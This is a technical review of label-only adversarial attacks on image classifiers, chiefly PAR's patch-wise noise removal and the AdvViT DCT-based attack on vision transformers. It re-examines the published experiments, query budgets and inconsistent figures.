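PAR is a greedy search: it takes the best-looking option at each step and never reverses a successful choice. Software testers use a similar method called delta debugging, which Zeller describes in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. It deletes parts of an input that crashes a program, trying large parts before small ones, and keeps each deletion only if the program still crashes. In one case, it reduced 896 lines of a web page to the single line that crashed the Mozilla browser. The crashing input corresponds to a misclassified image, and its parts to the noisy squares.

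Finding the smallest input that still causes the crash generally requires testing every combination of parts. With 16 search patches, there would be 65,536 combinations. Zeller therefore aims for a weaker result, 1-minimality, in which removing any single remaining part makes the crash disappear.

Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, list the assumptions under which deletion does find the smallest input. Two of them matter for PAR, and in terms of noise they are:

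- Monotonicity: if an image is misclassified, it stays misclassified when the attacker puts deleted noise back.
- Unambiguity: if two sets of noisy squares each fool the model, the squares that belong to both sets also fool it.

When unambiguity fails, the order of the deletions can change the result. Suppose three patches have noise magnitudes of 6, 5 and 5, and the image stays misclassified as long as the deletions take no more than 2 points from the wrong label's margin. The noise in the first patch contributes 2 points to that margin, and the noise in each of the others contributes 1. PAR deletes the noise of magnitude 6 first and can then delete nothing else, which leaves a distance of √50 ≈ 7.07. Deleting both 5s instead would have left a distance of 6. The attacker could not see the points and so could not know that the first deletion would use up the whole margin.

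When monotonicity fails, a patch that PAR could not clean may become removable later. Random noise can push the model towards the correct label in some places, and deleting it there increases the margin for the wrong label. A patch that PAR failed to clean earlier might then be removable, but PAR does not test it again at the same size. The next round tests only its quarters, and after the last round PAR does no more tests.

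The noise in some pairs of patches may be removable only together. In a computer program, deleting an opening bracket without its closing bracket can cause a syntax error that hides a crash, while deleting both preserves the crash. A classifier could likewise return the correct label when the noise is removed from either patch alone, but a wrong label when it is removed from both. PAR would keep the noise in both patches unless a larger square covered them.

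If monotonicity does hold, testing each patch once is enough for PAR to guarantee a 1-minimal result at the finest patch size, provided the query budget doesn't run out. Any later image contains less noise than the one on which a deletion failed, so the same deletion would fail again. PAR could also skip some queries. In the worked example, removing all the noise from the patch with noise 4 failed in the first round. Once three of that patch's quarters are clean, cleaning the fourth would leave the whole patch clean, with even less noise elsewhere than in the first test, so it must fail too.

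Tao and Xue skip this kind of redundant test in software. Monotonicity is not certain, so their method estimates it from earlier tests and skips more tests when the evidence for it is strong. This cut processing time by 59.2% compared with CHISEL, an existing tool. None of the papers discussed here applies the idea to PAR, and random noise may violate monotonicity more often than programs do.

Repeating tests would guard against failures of monotonicity, but it could take many queries. Delta debugging keeps testing until no single deletion works, and Zeller puts its worst case at n² + 3n tests for n parts, or about 1.05 million for 1,024 search patches. Moon and colleagues let their search undo earlier choices by alternating between additions and removals, but they rank these moves by changes in the model's score, which a label-only attacker cannot see.

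PAR also misses noise that the attacker could reduce but not delete. In a patch with a noise sensitivity of 0.3, PAR leaves all the noise unless it can clear some smaller square inside the patch. This is Zhou and colleagues' main criticism, and they add that it makes the images look worse. The noise that PAR leaves keeps its full starting strength, so on a target that needed a typical change of 64 steps, the remaining squares would look like blocks of heavy static.

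When patches contribute equally to the wrong label, deleting all the noise in some of them also reduces the L2 distance less than shrinking the noise in all of them. Suppose two patches each have noise of magnitude 10, their contributions are equal and proportional to their noise, and the image stays misclassified if half of the total contribution remains. Deleting one patch's noise leaves a distance of 10, while halving the noise in both leaves 7.07. Deletion is better when one patch contributes little or nothing, so PAR depends on the uneven sensitivity that Shi and colleagues observed in their maps.

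### Handing the image to another attack

Shi and colleagues also propose using PAR as a starting point for other attacks, because it leaves noise that could still be reduced. PAR runs until it reaches the minimum patch size, and the next attack starts from PAR's final image instead of a random one. Both attacks share one query budget. In the timing test, they used 50 queries for the starting noise, 60 for PAR and the remaining 890 for the second attack.

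In that test, PAR reduced the distance by an average of 0.673 per query, compared with 0.040 for the Boundary Attack and 0.044 for CAB. This comparison is skewed in PAR's favour, because PAR ran for only 60 queries, when there was still plenty of noise to remove, while the other attacks ran for 950. Even so, PAR reduced the distance by about 40 in its 60 queries, roughly as much as the Boundary Attack (38) or CAB (42) did in 950.

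PAR produces a valid adversarial image by itself, so Zhou and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it can serve only as a starting point for other attacks. But using it as a starting point does address the problem of partial reduction. HopSkipJump and SurFree both begin with a bisection that scales all the noise by the same factor, which can shrink the noise in squares that PAR could not clean without adding any to the squares it did clean.

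Shi and colleagues also argue that PAR reduces the search space for the next attack and may let it concentrate on the sensitive regions, but this depends on the attack. The Boundary Attack's sideways steps put noise back into clean patches. If each step stayed at a tenth of the current distance, after 100 successful moves only about 37% of the noise's squared magnitude would still follow the pattern that PAR left. The attack usually shrinks its steps, which slows this process, but its main benefit from PAR is a shorter starting distance.

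CAB can make better use of the pattern because it scales its random changes to the noise already present, which leaves clean squares clean. PAR also makes the noise uneven within a few dozen queries, so this scaling is useful to CAB from the start. The squares that remain noisy are those where PAR tried and failed to remove the noise.

This process resembles sparse attacks, which try to change as few pixels as possible. Shi and colleagues argue that the two are hardly comparable, because PAR aims to reduce the L2 distance and because sparse attacks usually need extra information, such as other adversarial images. The aims do differ, but not all sparse attacks need extra information, since Pointwise and SparseEvo also rely on labels to guide their search.

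## What the original experiments show

Shi and colleagues compared PAR with seven other label-only attacks on 18 classifiers, of which eight were CNNs and ten were transformers or hybrids. They also started each of those seven from PAR's final image to test whether that image is a better starting point than random noise.

### Models, images and budget

Shi and colleagues picked 10,000 validation images from ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-1k that all the target models classified correctly. They took another 2,000 from Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and much smaller pictures. Using only images that every model gets right makes the comparison between models fairer, but it favours easy pictures, which probably need more noise before a model misclassifies them.

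Only the ImageNet-1k tests include both CNNs and transformers. The targets on ImageNet-21k are all transformers or hybrids, and those on Tiny-ImageNet are all CNNs. Therefore, only the ImageNet-1k results can support a claim that PAR works especially well against ViTs.

The other attacks could use up to 1,000 queries per image. PAR stops once it has tried its smallest squares, so on its own it used an average of 250 or fewer on VGG-19 and on ViT-S/16, a small ViT with 16-pixel model patches. When another attack follows PAR, the two share the 1,000 queries.

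The results are median and average L2 distances, computed on pixel values from 0 to 1, the scale Maho and colleagues also used for SurFree.

### Distances on ImageNet-1k

The table gives the median distance for each attack, with the average in brackets.

| Attack | ViT-S/16 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | 96.25 (92.94) | 58.60 (54.71) | 34.80 (34.67) |
| PAR | 15.10 (30.75) | 9.19 (10.60) | 6.25 (7.09) |
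| Biased Boundary | 13.86 (28.36) | 9.00 (9.78) | 5.44 (6.85) |
| Boundary | 21.52 (36.53) | 16.25 (18.17) | 8.96 (10.92) |
| PAR, then Boundary | 11.09 (27.81) | 7.29 (9.19) | 4.82 (5.90) |
| SurFree | 15.88 (32.09) | 12.27 (14.57) | 5.05 (8.02) |
| PAR, then SurFree | 9.79 (26.32) | 6.08 (7.88) | 3.31 (4.88) |
| CAB | 18.69 (44.85) | 11.20 (19.52) | 3.95 (9.07) |
| PAR, then CAB | 6.19 (24.96) | 4.73 (6.86) | 2.51 (4.29) |

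Used alone, PAR beat the Boundary Attack on all three models, with far fewer queries. But the Biased Boundary Attack, which takes smooth random steps, reached a smaller median than PAR on all three, and SurFree and CAB also did better on VGG-19. Shi and colleagues report ImageNet-1k results for two more transformers, ViT-Tiny and ViT-L/16. Across all eight models, which also include DenseNet-161, SENet-154 and the hybrid R26-S32, PAR used alone had the smallest median of any attack only on ViT-L/16.

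PAR alone did worse where there was less noise to remove. CAB had lower median noise than PAR on all five transformers and hybrids in the main ImageNet-21k results. On Tiny-ImageNet, CAB, SurFree and the Biased Boundary Attack all beat PAR on all four CNNs. The abstract's claim that PAR achieves much lower noise with the same number of queries fits the combined attacks much better than PAR alone.

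PAR followed by CAB had the smallest median noise distance on all eight ImageNet-1k models. On ViT-S/16, it left a third as much noise as CAB alone. The resulting distance of 6.19 would change each value by about four steps on the scale from 0 to 255 if the noise were spread over the whole picture. But CAB leaves most clean squares clean, so the remaining noise should be denser and easier to see.

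PAR accounts for nearly all of the improvement in two of the combinations. On ViT-S/16, HopSkipJump alone left a median of 65.81, and Sign-OPT alone left 83.47. Run after PAR, they reached 14.55 and 14.23, barely below PAR's own 15.10, although they had about 750 queries left. Both attacks seem to have accomplished little in these tests, so their large improvements after PAR are weak evidence that PAR helps a search that is already effective.

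SurFree benefited least consistently. Starting from PAR's image raised its median slightly on three models:

| Target | SurFree: median (average) | PAR, then SurFree: median (average) |
|---|---|---|
| R-Ti/16, a small hybrid, on ImageNet-21k | 0.949 (2.250) | 1.008 (1.912) |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21k | 3.343 (9.349) | 3.412 (8.187) |
| Inception-v3 on Tiny-ImageNet | 0.627 (1.233) | 0.629 (1.171) |

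The averages fell in all three cases. PAR probably helps SurFree on the difficult images and wastes queries on the easy ones, where SurFree would have removed most of the noise anyway.

### Dividing by the starting noise

The distances in the first table are larger on ViT-S/16 than on the CNNs under every attack, but the starting noise was also larger there. Dividing each median distance by the median starting noise gives a better idea of how well the search itself worked. The next table orders the eight ImageNet-1k models by starting noise. Its last two columns show how much starting from PAR's image reduced the median distance that the Boundary Attack and CAB reached.

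| Model | Starting noise | Left by PAR | Left by Boundary | Reduction for Boundary | Reduction for CAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (CNN) | 34.80 | 18% | 26% | 46% | 36% |
| ViT-Tiny | 41.61 | 13% | 20% | 42% | 53% |
| SENet-154 (CNN) | 49.52 | 16% | 29% | 54% | 60% |
| DenseNet-161 (CNN) | 54.38 | 19% | 27% | 53% | 56% |
| ResNet-101 (CNN) | 58.60 | 16% | 28% | 55% | 58% |
| R26-S32 (hybrid) | 94.72 | 16% | 30% | 59% | 62% |
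| ViT-S/16 | 96.25 | 16% | 22% | 48% | 67% |
| ViT-L/16 | 122.67 | 21% | 32% | 47% | 73% |

On this measure, PAR was no more effective on ViTs than on CNNs. It left about 16% of the median starting noise on both ViT-S/16 and ResNet-101. The Boundary Attack, which Shi and colleagues present as badly suited to ViTs, removed more of the noise on ViT-S/16, leaving 22%, than on ResNet-101, where it left 28%. R26-S32 and ViT-L/16 were the only models on which it left a larger share than on every CNN.

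PAR improved the Boundary Attack by 46% to 55% on the CNNs and by 42% to 59% on the other models, so it did not help more on transformers. The largest improvement was on R26-S32, which is partly a CNN.

The improvement for CAB tends to be larger when the starting noise is higher. It rises from the top of the table to the bottom, except at SENet-154. ViT-Tiny fits this order even though it had less starting noise than three of the four CNNs. One likely reason is that CAB works best on uneven noise, so it gains more from PAR when there is more even noise to clear first. Eight models are too few to rule out other explanations, such as model size, since the ViTs at the bottom of the table are also larger than ViT-Tiny.

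Shi and colleagues chose only images that both ViT-Tiny and ResNet-101 classified correctly, yet random noise fooled ViT-Tiny at a lower median distance than it fooled ResNet-101. This counts against the idea that ViTs as a class need more starting noise.

The dataset matters even more than the choice between ViT-S/16 and ResNet-101. ViT-S/16 had a median starting noise of 96.25 on ImageNet-1k but only 40.52 on ImageNet-21k. For ViT-L/16, the median fell from 122.67 to 23.59. ImageNet-21k has many more labels, some very close in meaning, so a wrong label is probably easier to reach. The images differ too, so the results can't show how much of the drop comes from the labels.

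### Images that keep most of their noise

The averages are less favourable to PAR on ViT-S/16, where it left 33% of the average starting noise, compared with 19% on ResNet-101. The Boundary Attack left 39% on ViT-S/16 and 33% on ResNet-101. The average noise left after PAR was 2.9 times as large on ViT-S/16 as on ResNet-101, although the average starting noise was only 1.7 times as large.

An average far above the median usually means a minority of cases are very bad. The starting noise had no such minority, since its average on ViT-S/16 was slightly below its median. The gap must therefore have arisen during the search, most likely because nearly every deletion fails on a group of images.

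The follow-up attacks support this reading. After PAR, the seven attacks' median noise on ViT-S/16 ranged from 6.19 to 14.55, but their averages all fell between 24.96 and 30.05. Choosing a better attack more than halved the noise on a typical image but changed the average much less, as one would expect if all seven failed on the worst images.

By a rough calculation, about 19% of the images on ViT-S/16 must belong to the stubborn group to produce the reported average of 24.96. This assumes that the stubborn images keep the full average starting noise of 92.94. It also assumes that the ordinary images have the same ratio of average to median as ResNet-101 had after PAR and CAB (1.45), which puts their average at about 9. The same calculation gives about 4% for ViT-Tiny and 30% for ViT-L/16. On ImageNet-21k, it gives about 4% for ViT-S/16, so the architecture alone cannot be the cause.

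These percentages are only illustrations, because many moderately bad results could produce the same averages. For HopSkipJump, Chen and colleagues reported the first and third quartiles of the distances and the share of images below various thresholds. Figures like these would show whether the stubborn group exists.

If it does, one possible explanation is that a larger ViT needs very few clean patches to recognise some objects, as the corruption tests by Gu and colleagues suggest for DeiT. PAR's first deletion covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, a sixteenth of the picture, and might already restore the correct label on such an image.

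Shi and colleagues also show five example images attacked on R26-S32. PAR alone left distances from 16.87 to 42.28, all above its median of 14.71 for that model, so the examples understate PAR's typical performance. Starting from PAR's image improved the results of the Boundary Attack, SurFree and CAB on all five. CAB after PAR left a distance of 7.59 on one image and 30.37 on another.

### How much of the picture PAR cleans

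PAR deletes noise from some areas and leaves the rest at full strength, so the cleaned area can be estimated from the remaining distance. If the starting noise is spread evenly, the fraction of the image that is still noisy is the square of the fraction of the distance that remains. On a typical image, 15.7% of the starting distance remains, so about 2.5% of the image would still be noisy, or about 25 of the 1,024 squares in PAR's finest grid. The estimate is the same for ViT-S/16 and ResNet-101.

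This could mean that most of the noise contributed nothing, or that the starting noise was much stronger than necessary, since PAR doubles it until the model gives a wrong label. The HopSkipJump results help to distinguish these explanations. HopSkipJump begins with a bisection that shrinks all the noise evenly as far as the decision boundary, and its later steps can only reduce the distance further. Its final median on ViT-S/16 was 65.81, so the median after the bisection was at least that high. If HopSkipJump had the same starting images as PAR, shrinking the noise evenly reduced the median by at most about 32%.

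On a typical image, reducing all the noise by about a third was enough to restore the correct label. Yet PAR could remove the noise from about 97% of the area without restoring it, provided PAR chose the squares well and left the remaining noise at full strength. Surplus noise alone cannot explain this difference, so the location of the noise clearly matters too, as Shi and colleagues argue from their sensitivity maps.

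Deleting noise patch by patch also worked better on the CNN, ResNet-101, where PAR removed 84% of the median noise and shrinking the noise evenly removed at most 40%. This supports deletion as a way to remove random noise from images in general, but it doesn't support the claim that ViTs are special in this respect.

### Which square sizes do the work

Shi and colleagues varied the initial and minimum widths of PAR's squares on VGG-19 and ViT-S/16. They used the rest of the 1,000 queries for the Boundary Attack, so the distances below reflect both attacks, not PAR alone. The last three rows come from the appendix, where PAR continues down to single pixels.

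| Initial and minimum width | PAR queries, VGG-19 | Median distance, VGG-19 | PAR queries, ViT-S/16 | Median distance, ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 and 56 | 17 | 6.21 | 17 | 10.35 |
| 112 and 14 | 97 | 5.07 | 123 | 9.32 |
| 112 and 7 | 196 | 4.31 | 249 | 8.76 |
| 56 and 7 | 203 | 4.34 | 247 | 8.62 |
| 28 and 7 | 238 | 4.60 | 290 | 9.01 |
| 14 and 7 | 415 | 4.79 | 449 | 9.17 |
| 56 and 1 | 812 | 4.95 | 831 | 8.97 |
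| 14 and 1 | 882 | 5.98 | 909 | 11.88 |
| 7 and 1 | 945 | 13.05 | 970 | 24.93 |

In the first row, PAR used only 17 queries, all on squares at least 56 pixels wide, and brought the final median on ViT-S/16 down to 10.35. The Boundary Attack alone left a median of 21.52 in the main comparison. About 230 more PAR queries, on smaller squares, lowered the median only to 8.62. On VGG-19, the smaller squares contributed more, reducing the median from 6.21 to 4.31.

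The ViT gained less than the CNN from squares smaller than 56 pixels, although squares of roughly 16 pixels, the size of its model patches, might have been expected to work well. However, none of the widths matched the model's grid.

The initial patch width made little difference as long as PAR went down to 7 pixels. Starting at 14 pixels instead of 56 took 202 more queries on ViT-S/16 and raised the final median by 6%.

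Going below a width of 7 pixels wasted queries. From an initial width of 56, continuing to single pixels raised the average number of queries on ViT-S/16 from 247 to 831, and the final distance rose from 8.62 to 8.97. The Boundary Attack would have made better use of the extra queries. In the last row, one full round at a width of 7 would need 1,024 queries, more than the entire budget, so PAR must have run out of queries on many images before testing every square once.

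56 and 7 were sensible settings for the main experiments, since they gave the best median on ViT-S/16 and came within 1% of the best on VGG-19. The paper does not mention a separate set of images for choosing them, but the good settings performed too similarly for this to have inflated PAR's results much.

### Targeted attacks

In the targeted test, Shi and colleagues attacked R26-S32, starting from a random picture of the target class. The median distances were:

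| Attack | Median distance | Share of the starting distance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 152.30 | 100% |
| PAR | 39.82 | 26% |
| Boundary | 52.58 | 35% |
| SurFree | 57.81 | 38% |
| Biased Boundary | 67.73 | 44% |
| Evolutionary | 69.40 | 46% |
| HopSkipJump | 92.18 | 61% |

PAR outperformed every other attack here, including the Biased Boundary Attack, which had a smaller median than PAR in the untargeted test on the same model. This is probably because much of the target-class photograph is background that the model may not need, so PAR can restore the original picture there and keep the parts that show the target class.

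The result is closer to a collage of two photographs than to one photograph with faint noise. A distance of 39.82 is about 26 steps per value if spread evenly over the image. If the two photographs differ by about the same amount everywhere, the 26% corresponds to about 7% of the area still showing the target-class photograph.

Unlike in the untargeted test on R26-S32, the average after PAR (40.79) was close to the median, so there is no sign of a group of images whose noise PAR barely reduced. The test covers only one model, a hybrid, and omits CAB, Sign-OPT and all the combinations, so it does not show whether PAR is also a good starting point for targeted attacks.

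### Noise removed per query

In the efficiency test by Shi and colleagues, PAR removed about as much noise in 60 queries as the Boundary Attack did in 950, or about 17 times as much per query. This comparison is misleading because a method's rate depends on its starting point, as the combined runs show. PAR followed by the Boundary Attack removed 0.044 units per query over 950 queries, or about 42 units in total. If PAR's 60 queries again removed 40 units, the Boundary Attack removed only between 1 and 2 with its 890 queries, and its rate was less than a twentieth of what it had achieved from random noise. CAB removed about 4 units after PAR, compared with about 42 from random noise.

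Early noise is easier to remove. A fairer comparison would also stop the Boundary Attack after 60 queries, or compare total reductions over the full budget. By the second measure, starting with PAR increased the Boundary Attack's total reduction from 38 units to 42, about 10%. That can still be a large improvement in the final distance, because the last few units make up most of the remaining noise.

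The appendix also contains the paper's only timings. A query took between 0.029 and 0.038 seconds for every method except PAR followed by CAB, which took 0.074 seconds, twice as long as CAB alone. Shi and colleagues describe the times as similar and do not comment on the exception. Since neither PAR nor CAB was slow by itself, the slowdown more likely came from other work on the same machine than from the attack.

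This test targeted R-Ti/16. The average starting noise for that model on ImageNet-21k was 14.30, so no attack could have removed 40 units there. The test must have used a different dataset, presumably ImageNet-1k.

### Figures that do not fit together

Several other numbers raise doubts about how Shi and colleagues ran the experiments or compiled the tables. The oddest are for R50-S32, a hybrid tested on ImageNet-21k. After PAR, six attacks (HopSkipJump, Biased Boundary, Evolutionary, Boundary, SurFree and CAB) all had a median of exactly 2.218, though their averages ranged from 5.437 to 8.550. Six random searches should not produce the same median to three decimal places over thousands of images.

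Either a copying error or a very small sample would explain the identical medians. The median would be 2.218 for all six attacks if PAR left one image at that value, none of the attacks could improve it, and it fell in the middle of a short list each time.

The paper also reports two different results for the same combination of attacks. On ViT-S/16, PAR followed by the Boundary Attack has a median of 11.09 and an average of 27.81 in the main comparison. In the patch-size test, with the same widths of 56 and 7 and the same budget, the median is 8.62 and the average is 17.08. Repeating a random attack on 10,000 images would not change the average by more than a third. Shi and colleagues probably used different images for the two tests, but they do not describe a second selection.

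Given the timings, it is reasonable to ask whether every experiment used all 10,000 images. At 0.03 seconds per query, 1,000 queries on each of 10,000 images take about three and a half days. The main ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k tables cover 11 combinations of model and dataset, each tested with seven rival attacks, with and without PAR. Running all of these one query at a time would take about 535 days on one graphics card, or more than four months on the four cards that Shi and colleagues report using. Processing many images at once could shorten this considerably, so the calculation does not prove that they used fewer images.

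The sample size matters because the paper gives no error bars. With 10,000 images, chance could hardly explain the difference between medians of 21.52 and 11.09 on ViT-S/16. With 100 images, a few more or fewer hard-to-attack images could shift the averages by several units, and PAR's narrow losses to the Biased Boundary Attack would mean little. The direction of the main result is more certain than its size, since PAR improved the Boundary Attack on every model in the tables.

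### Tests the paper leaves out

All eight CNN designs predate the first ViT, and the transformers do not include DeiT or Swin, two widely used families. Zhou and colleagues later tested PAR on both families and found that it left much more noise on them than on CNNs. Shi and colleagues also ran three of the attacks for up to 3,000 queries, but only on transformers and hybrids, so these curves cannot show whether PAR's benefit lasts longer on a ViT than on a CNN.

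The largest omission is a statistic connecting PAR's success to the uneven noise sensitivity of ViTs, which Shi and colleagues give as the explanation. They could have measured how unevenly each image's patches tolerated deletion and then checked whether PAR helped most on the most uneven images. PAR left the smallest share of the noise on ViT-Tiny, the model used for the sensitivity maps, but without such figures for the other models, this could be a coincidence.

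The original experiments also did not test the parts of PAR separately. Comparing PAR with a version that deletes squares in random order would show how much the ranking by noise magnitude contributes. The ranking may contribute very little in the first round, when all the squares hold nearly the same amount of noise.

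## Shaping the noise inside each patch, and a re-test of patch removal

PAR can keep or delete the noise in a patch, but it cannot weaken it. Zhou and colleagues designed AdvViT to adjust the noise in each patch by degrees instead. They also re-tested PAR, which left much more noise than the best competing attack on every transformer they tried.

### How AdvViT narrows the search

AdvViT cuts the original image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each square, separately for red, green and blue. The DCT, which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites the 256 pixel values as 256 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern:

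F(u, v) = (2/d) Σₛ Σₜ P(s, t) · cos[(2s + 1)uπ / 2d] · cos[(2t + 1)vπ / 2d]

P(s, t) is the pixel value in row s and column t, and d is the width of the square. The frequencies u and v run from 0 to 15. The coefficient at (0, 0) reflects the average brightness of the square, and higher frequencies describe finer detail.

The attack changes only the 3 by 3 lowest-frequency coefficients in each patch and channel, or 9 of 256. This cuts the search over the whole image from 150,528 dimensions to 196 × 3 × 9 = 5,292. The nine patterns can brighten a patch, shade it from one side to the other or add a single wave across it, but they cannot produce fine-grained noise.

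AdvViT then weights the patches by how busy they are. If qᵢ is the variance of the pixel values in patch i, the mask for that patch is

Mᵢ(u, v) = α · qᵢ / max(q) for the nine lowest frequencies, and 0 for all others

If a patch of sky has a hundredth of the variance of the busiest patch, its changes are a hundredth as large. This weighting is meant to put the noise where people are least likely to notice it. The weights depend only on the picture, so AdvViT sets them before its first query, whereas PAR uses its queries to find out which regions can lose their noise.

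AdvViT runs the Sign-OPT search on the DCT coefficients instead of the pixels. It draws several random directions, multiplies each by the mask and keeps the one that changes the label at the shortest distance. It then improves that direction with masked random probes. An inverse DCT turns each candidate into an image for the model to label. A second version, AdvViT+, uses Sign-OPT+, a variant that needs fewer queries.

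The constant α should have no effect in the published formulas, because it multiplies the starting direction, the probes and the updates equally and cancels when the search divides by the length of the direction. Yet Zhou and colleagues found that α = 4 worked best among seven values from 2 to 14. Their program must therefore use α in some way the formulas omit, perhaps by testing the starting noise at its original strength.

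Searching fewer dimensions makes each batch of probes more informative. On a flat boundary, an estimate from 200 probes has a cosine of about 0.03 with the best direction in 150,528 dimensions, but about 0.16 in 5,292. However, the smaller search space may exclude the best direction overall. If the closest permitted direction has a cosine of 0.5 with it, the search can't find an adversarial image at less than twice the true distance to the boundary.

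Zhou and colleagues tested blocks of low frequencies from 1 by 1 to 14 by 14 on DeiT-T, the smallest DeiT, with 100 images and 4,000 queries. Smaller blocks gave smaller distances, but with 1 by 1 and 2 by 2 blocks the attack failed to fool the model on some images. They chose 3 by 3, the smallest size that worked on every image.

### Whether the squares must match the model's patches

DeiT-T has model patches 16 pixels wide. To see whether AdvViT+ benefits from matching them, Zhou and colleagues tried three widths and kept the low-frequency block at 3/16 of the width each time:

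| Width of square | Width of the low-frequency block | Average L2 distance | Median L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 3.65 | 3.05 |
| 16 | 3 | 3.18 | 2.47 |
| 20 | 3.75 | 3.70 | 3.78 |

They conclude that the attack works best when its squares exactly match the model's patches, but their test does not isolate the effect of alignment. A block cannot be 1.5 or 3.75 coefficients wide, so they must have rounded, which changes the number of dimensions as well as the width. Squares of 20 pixels also do not fit evenly into a 224-pixel image. A cleaner test would keep 16-pixel squares and shift the grid by 8 pixels, so that only the alignment changed.

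The results on Swin also suggest that the attack's squares don't need to match the model's patches. Swin starts with patches 4 pixels wide and merges them in later layers, but AdvViT+ still used 16-pixel squares. Compared with Sign-OPT+, it reduced the average distance by 25% to 39% on three Swin models and by 11% to 39% on three DeiT models. Liu and colleagues, whose attack also applies a DCT to blocks of the image, report only "mild sensitivity" to the block size. Their method picks a size for each image, which takes about 15 queries on ordinary models.

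### Which part of AdvViT+ helps

Zhou and colleagues removed parts of AdvViT+ and measured how often the attack reached an L2 distance of 5 or less. Variant A searches all the DCT coefficients, and variant B searches only the low frequencies of each patch, without the variance weights. The table also includes their result for Sign-OPT+ on ordinary pixels.

| Model | Variant A | Sign-OPT+ on pixels | Variant B | AdvViT+ |
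|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 18% | 68% | 81% | 84% |
| DeiT-S | 13% | 45% | 63% | 72% |
| DeiT-B | 16% | 46% | 60% | 60% |
| Swin-T | 24% | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Swin-S | 15% | 34% | 33% | 34% |
| Swin-B | 13% | 31% | 46% | 50% |

The restriction to low frequencies explains only part of the large improvement from A to B. Variant A's results are identical to those of Sign-OPT on DCT coefficients, another attack in the paper, so it uses the older search. Variant B does at least as well as the complete AdvViT on every model, which suggests that it uses Sign-OPT+.

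Sign-OPT+ on pixels is therefore a better baseline than variant A. Compared with that baseline, the low-frequency restriction adds 13 to 18 percentage points on the DeiT models and Swin-B, and nothing on the other two. The variance weights add 18 points on Swin-T, 9 on DeiT-S and at most 4 elsewhere. With 100 images, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

Variant A is also suspiciously weak. A properly scaled DCT only rotates the space of images, and random Gaussian directions have the same distribution after a rotation. Sign-OPT should therefore do about as well on the full set of coefficients as on pixels. But on ResNet-50 its average distance was 13.28 on coefficients and 4.25 on pixels, so the two runs must have differed in something else, such as step size.

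No variant tests whether dividing the image into patches helps. A DCT of the whole image, limited to its 42 by 42 lowest frequencies, would have the same 5,292 dimensions without patches.

Compared with Sign-OPT+, the complete attack, AdvViT+, reduced the average distance on all six transformers but increased it on both CNNs, by 30% on ResNet-50 and 34% on VGG-16. This fits the idea that ViTs respond more to coarse changes and CNNs to fine ones.

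Another possible reason is that a restriction helps early in a search but hurts once the search nears the closest point to the original image that the restriction allows. Brunner and colleagues found that smooth steps helped on a CNN too, though in targeted attacks that were still far from the original image. If searches on CNNs progress faster, they would reach that limit sooner. On VGG-16, plain Sign-OPT reached a median of 0.43, while AdvViT+ stopped at 3.25.

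### PAR on DeiT and Swin

For the main comparison, Zhou and colleagues drew 100 random images from the ImageNet-1k validation set and ran eight attacks on two CNNs and six transformers. The table gives the average L2 distance for three of the attacks, with the median in brackets.

| Model | PAR | SurFree | AdvViT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.30 (4.52) | 8.10 (2.52) | 6.31 (4.41) |
| VGG-16 | 3.61 (1.48) | 14.79 (1.79) | 4.04 (3.25) |
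| DeiT-T | 13.73 (10.57) | 6.56 (2.81) | 3.06 (2.22) |
| DeiT-S | 31.53 (19.73) | 5.47 (3.82) | 4.06 (3.38) |
| DeiT-B | 52.47 (19.88) | 6.25 (3.98) | 5.76 (3.82) |
| Swin-T | 38.87 (19.51) | 9.48 (5.29) | 4.77 (3.64) |
| Swin-S | 48.39 (29.31) | 10.38 (4.76) | 7.30 (6.35) |
| Swin-B | 47.39 (23.40) | 8.03 (5.11) | 6.88 (5.60) |

PAR was designed for ViTs, but it compared best with its rivals on CNNs, where its averages were lower than SurFree's and no higher than AdvViT+'s. Its averages on the transformers were 2 to 8 times SurFree's.

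PAR did better on a typical image than its averages indicate. On DeiT-B, its average is 2.6 times its median, which again suggests that nearly every deletion failed on a group of images. But PAR's medians are still far above SurFree's.

PAR's remaining noise is also easy to see. Zhou and colleagues measured structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical. On DeiT-T, the median SSIM was 0.950 for PAR and 0.991 for AdvViT+. The variance weights seem to hide noise, since on ResNet-50 AdvViT+ had the highest SSIM of all eight attacks, although its median distance was nearly twice that of Sign-OPT.

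### How the original results and the re-test can both hold

PAR itself performed similarly in both papers, if one compares the ViT-S/16 of Shi and colleagues with DeiT-S, which is similar in size and design. What changed was the competition:

| Attack | ViT-S/16, original test: median (average) | DeiT-S, re-test: median (average) |
|---|---|---|
| PAR | 15.10 (30.75) | 19.73 (31.53) |
| SurFree | 15.88 (32.09) | 3.82 (5.47) |
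| Sign-OPT | 83.47 (83.78) | 15.57 (15.55) |

The most likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues allowed the other attacks more queries. Shi and colleagues stopped them at 1,000. Zhou and colleagues give a limit of 4,000 for tuning AdvViT but state none for the main comparison, and the indirect evidence conflicts. On DeiT-T, AdvViT+ averaged 3.06 in the main comparison and 3.18 in the patch-width test. These averages are close, and the paper reports the patch-width test between two tuning tests limited to 4,000 queries, which suggests the same limit throughout.

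The Sign-OPT result suggests a higher query limit. Sign-OPT averaged 4.25 on ResNet-50 in the re-test, while Cheng and colleagues had reported 23.19 after 4,000 queries and 2.99 after 30,000. Interpolating between their two figures on a logarithmic scale would put 4.25 at about 21,000 queries. Different images and starting points could also explain the gap, so the limit remains uncertain.

PAR cannot use such a budget, because it stops on its own after an average of about 250 queries on a small ViT. At a limit of 4,000, the other attacks would have had about 16 times as many. Zhou and colleagues tested PAR only by itself, whereas Shi and colleagues got their best results by passing PAR's image to another attack.

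Other differences may have contributed. DeiT's training uses heavy data augmentation, and the re-test does not report the starting noise. Shi and colleagues also rounded every image before submitting it, which can erase small probes. Zhou and colleagues do not mention rounding. If they did not round, Sign-OPT would have had an easier task.

In the original test on ViT-S/16, some images kept most of their noise, which pulled the average far above the median for every attack except HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT, which barely made progress. In the re-test on DeiT-S, SurFree's average was only 1.4 times its median. If the two models are comparable, a longer search can succeed on images where removing noise patch by patch does not.

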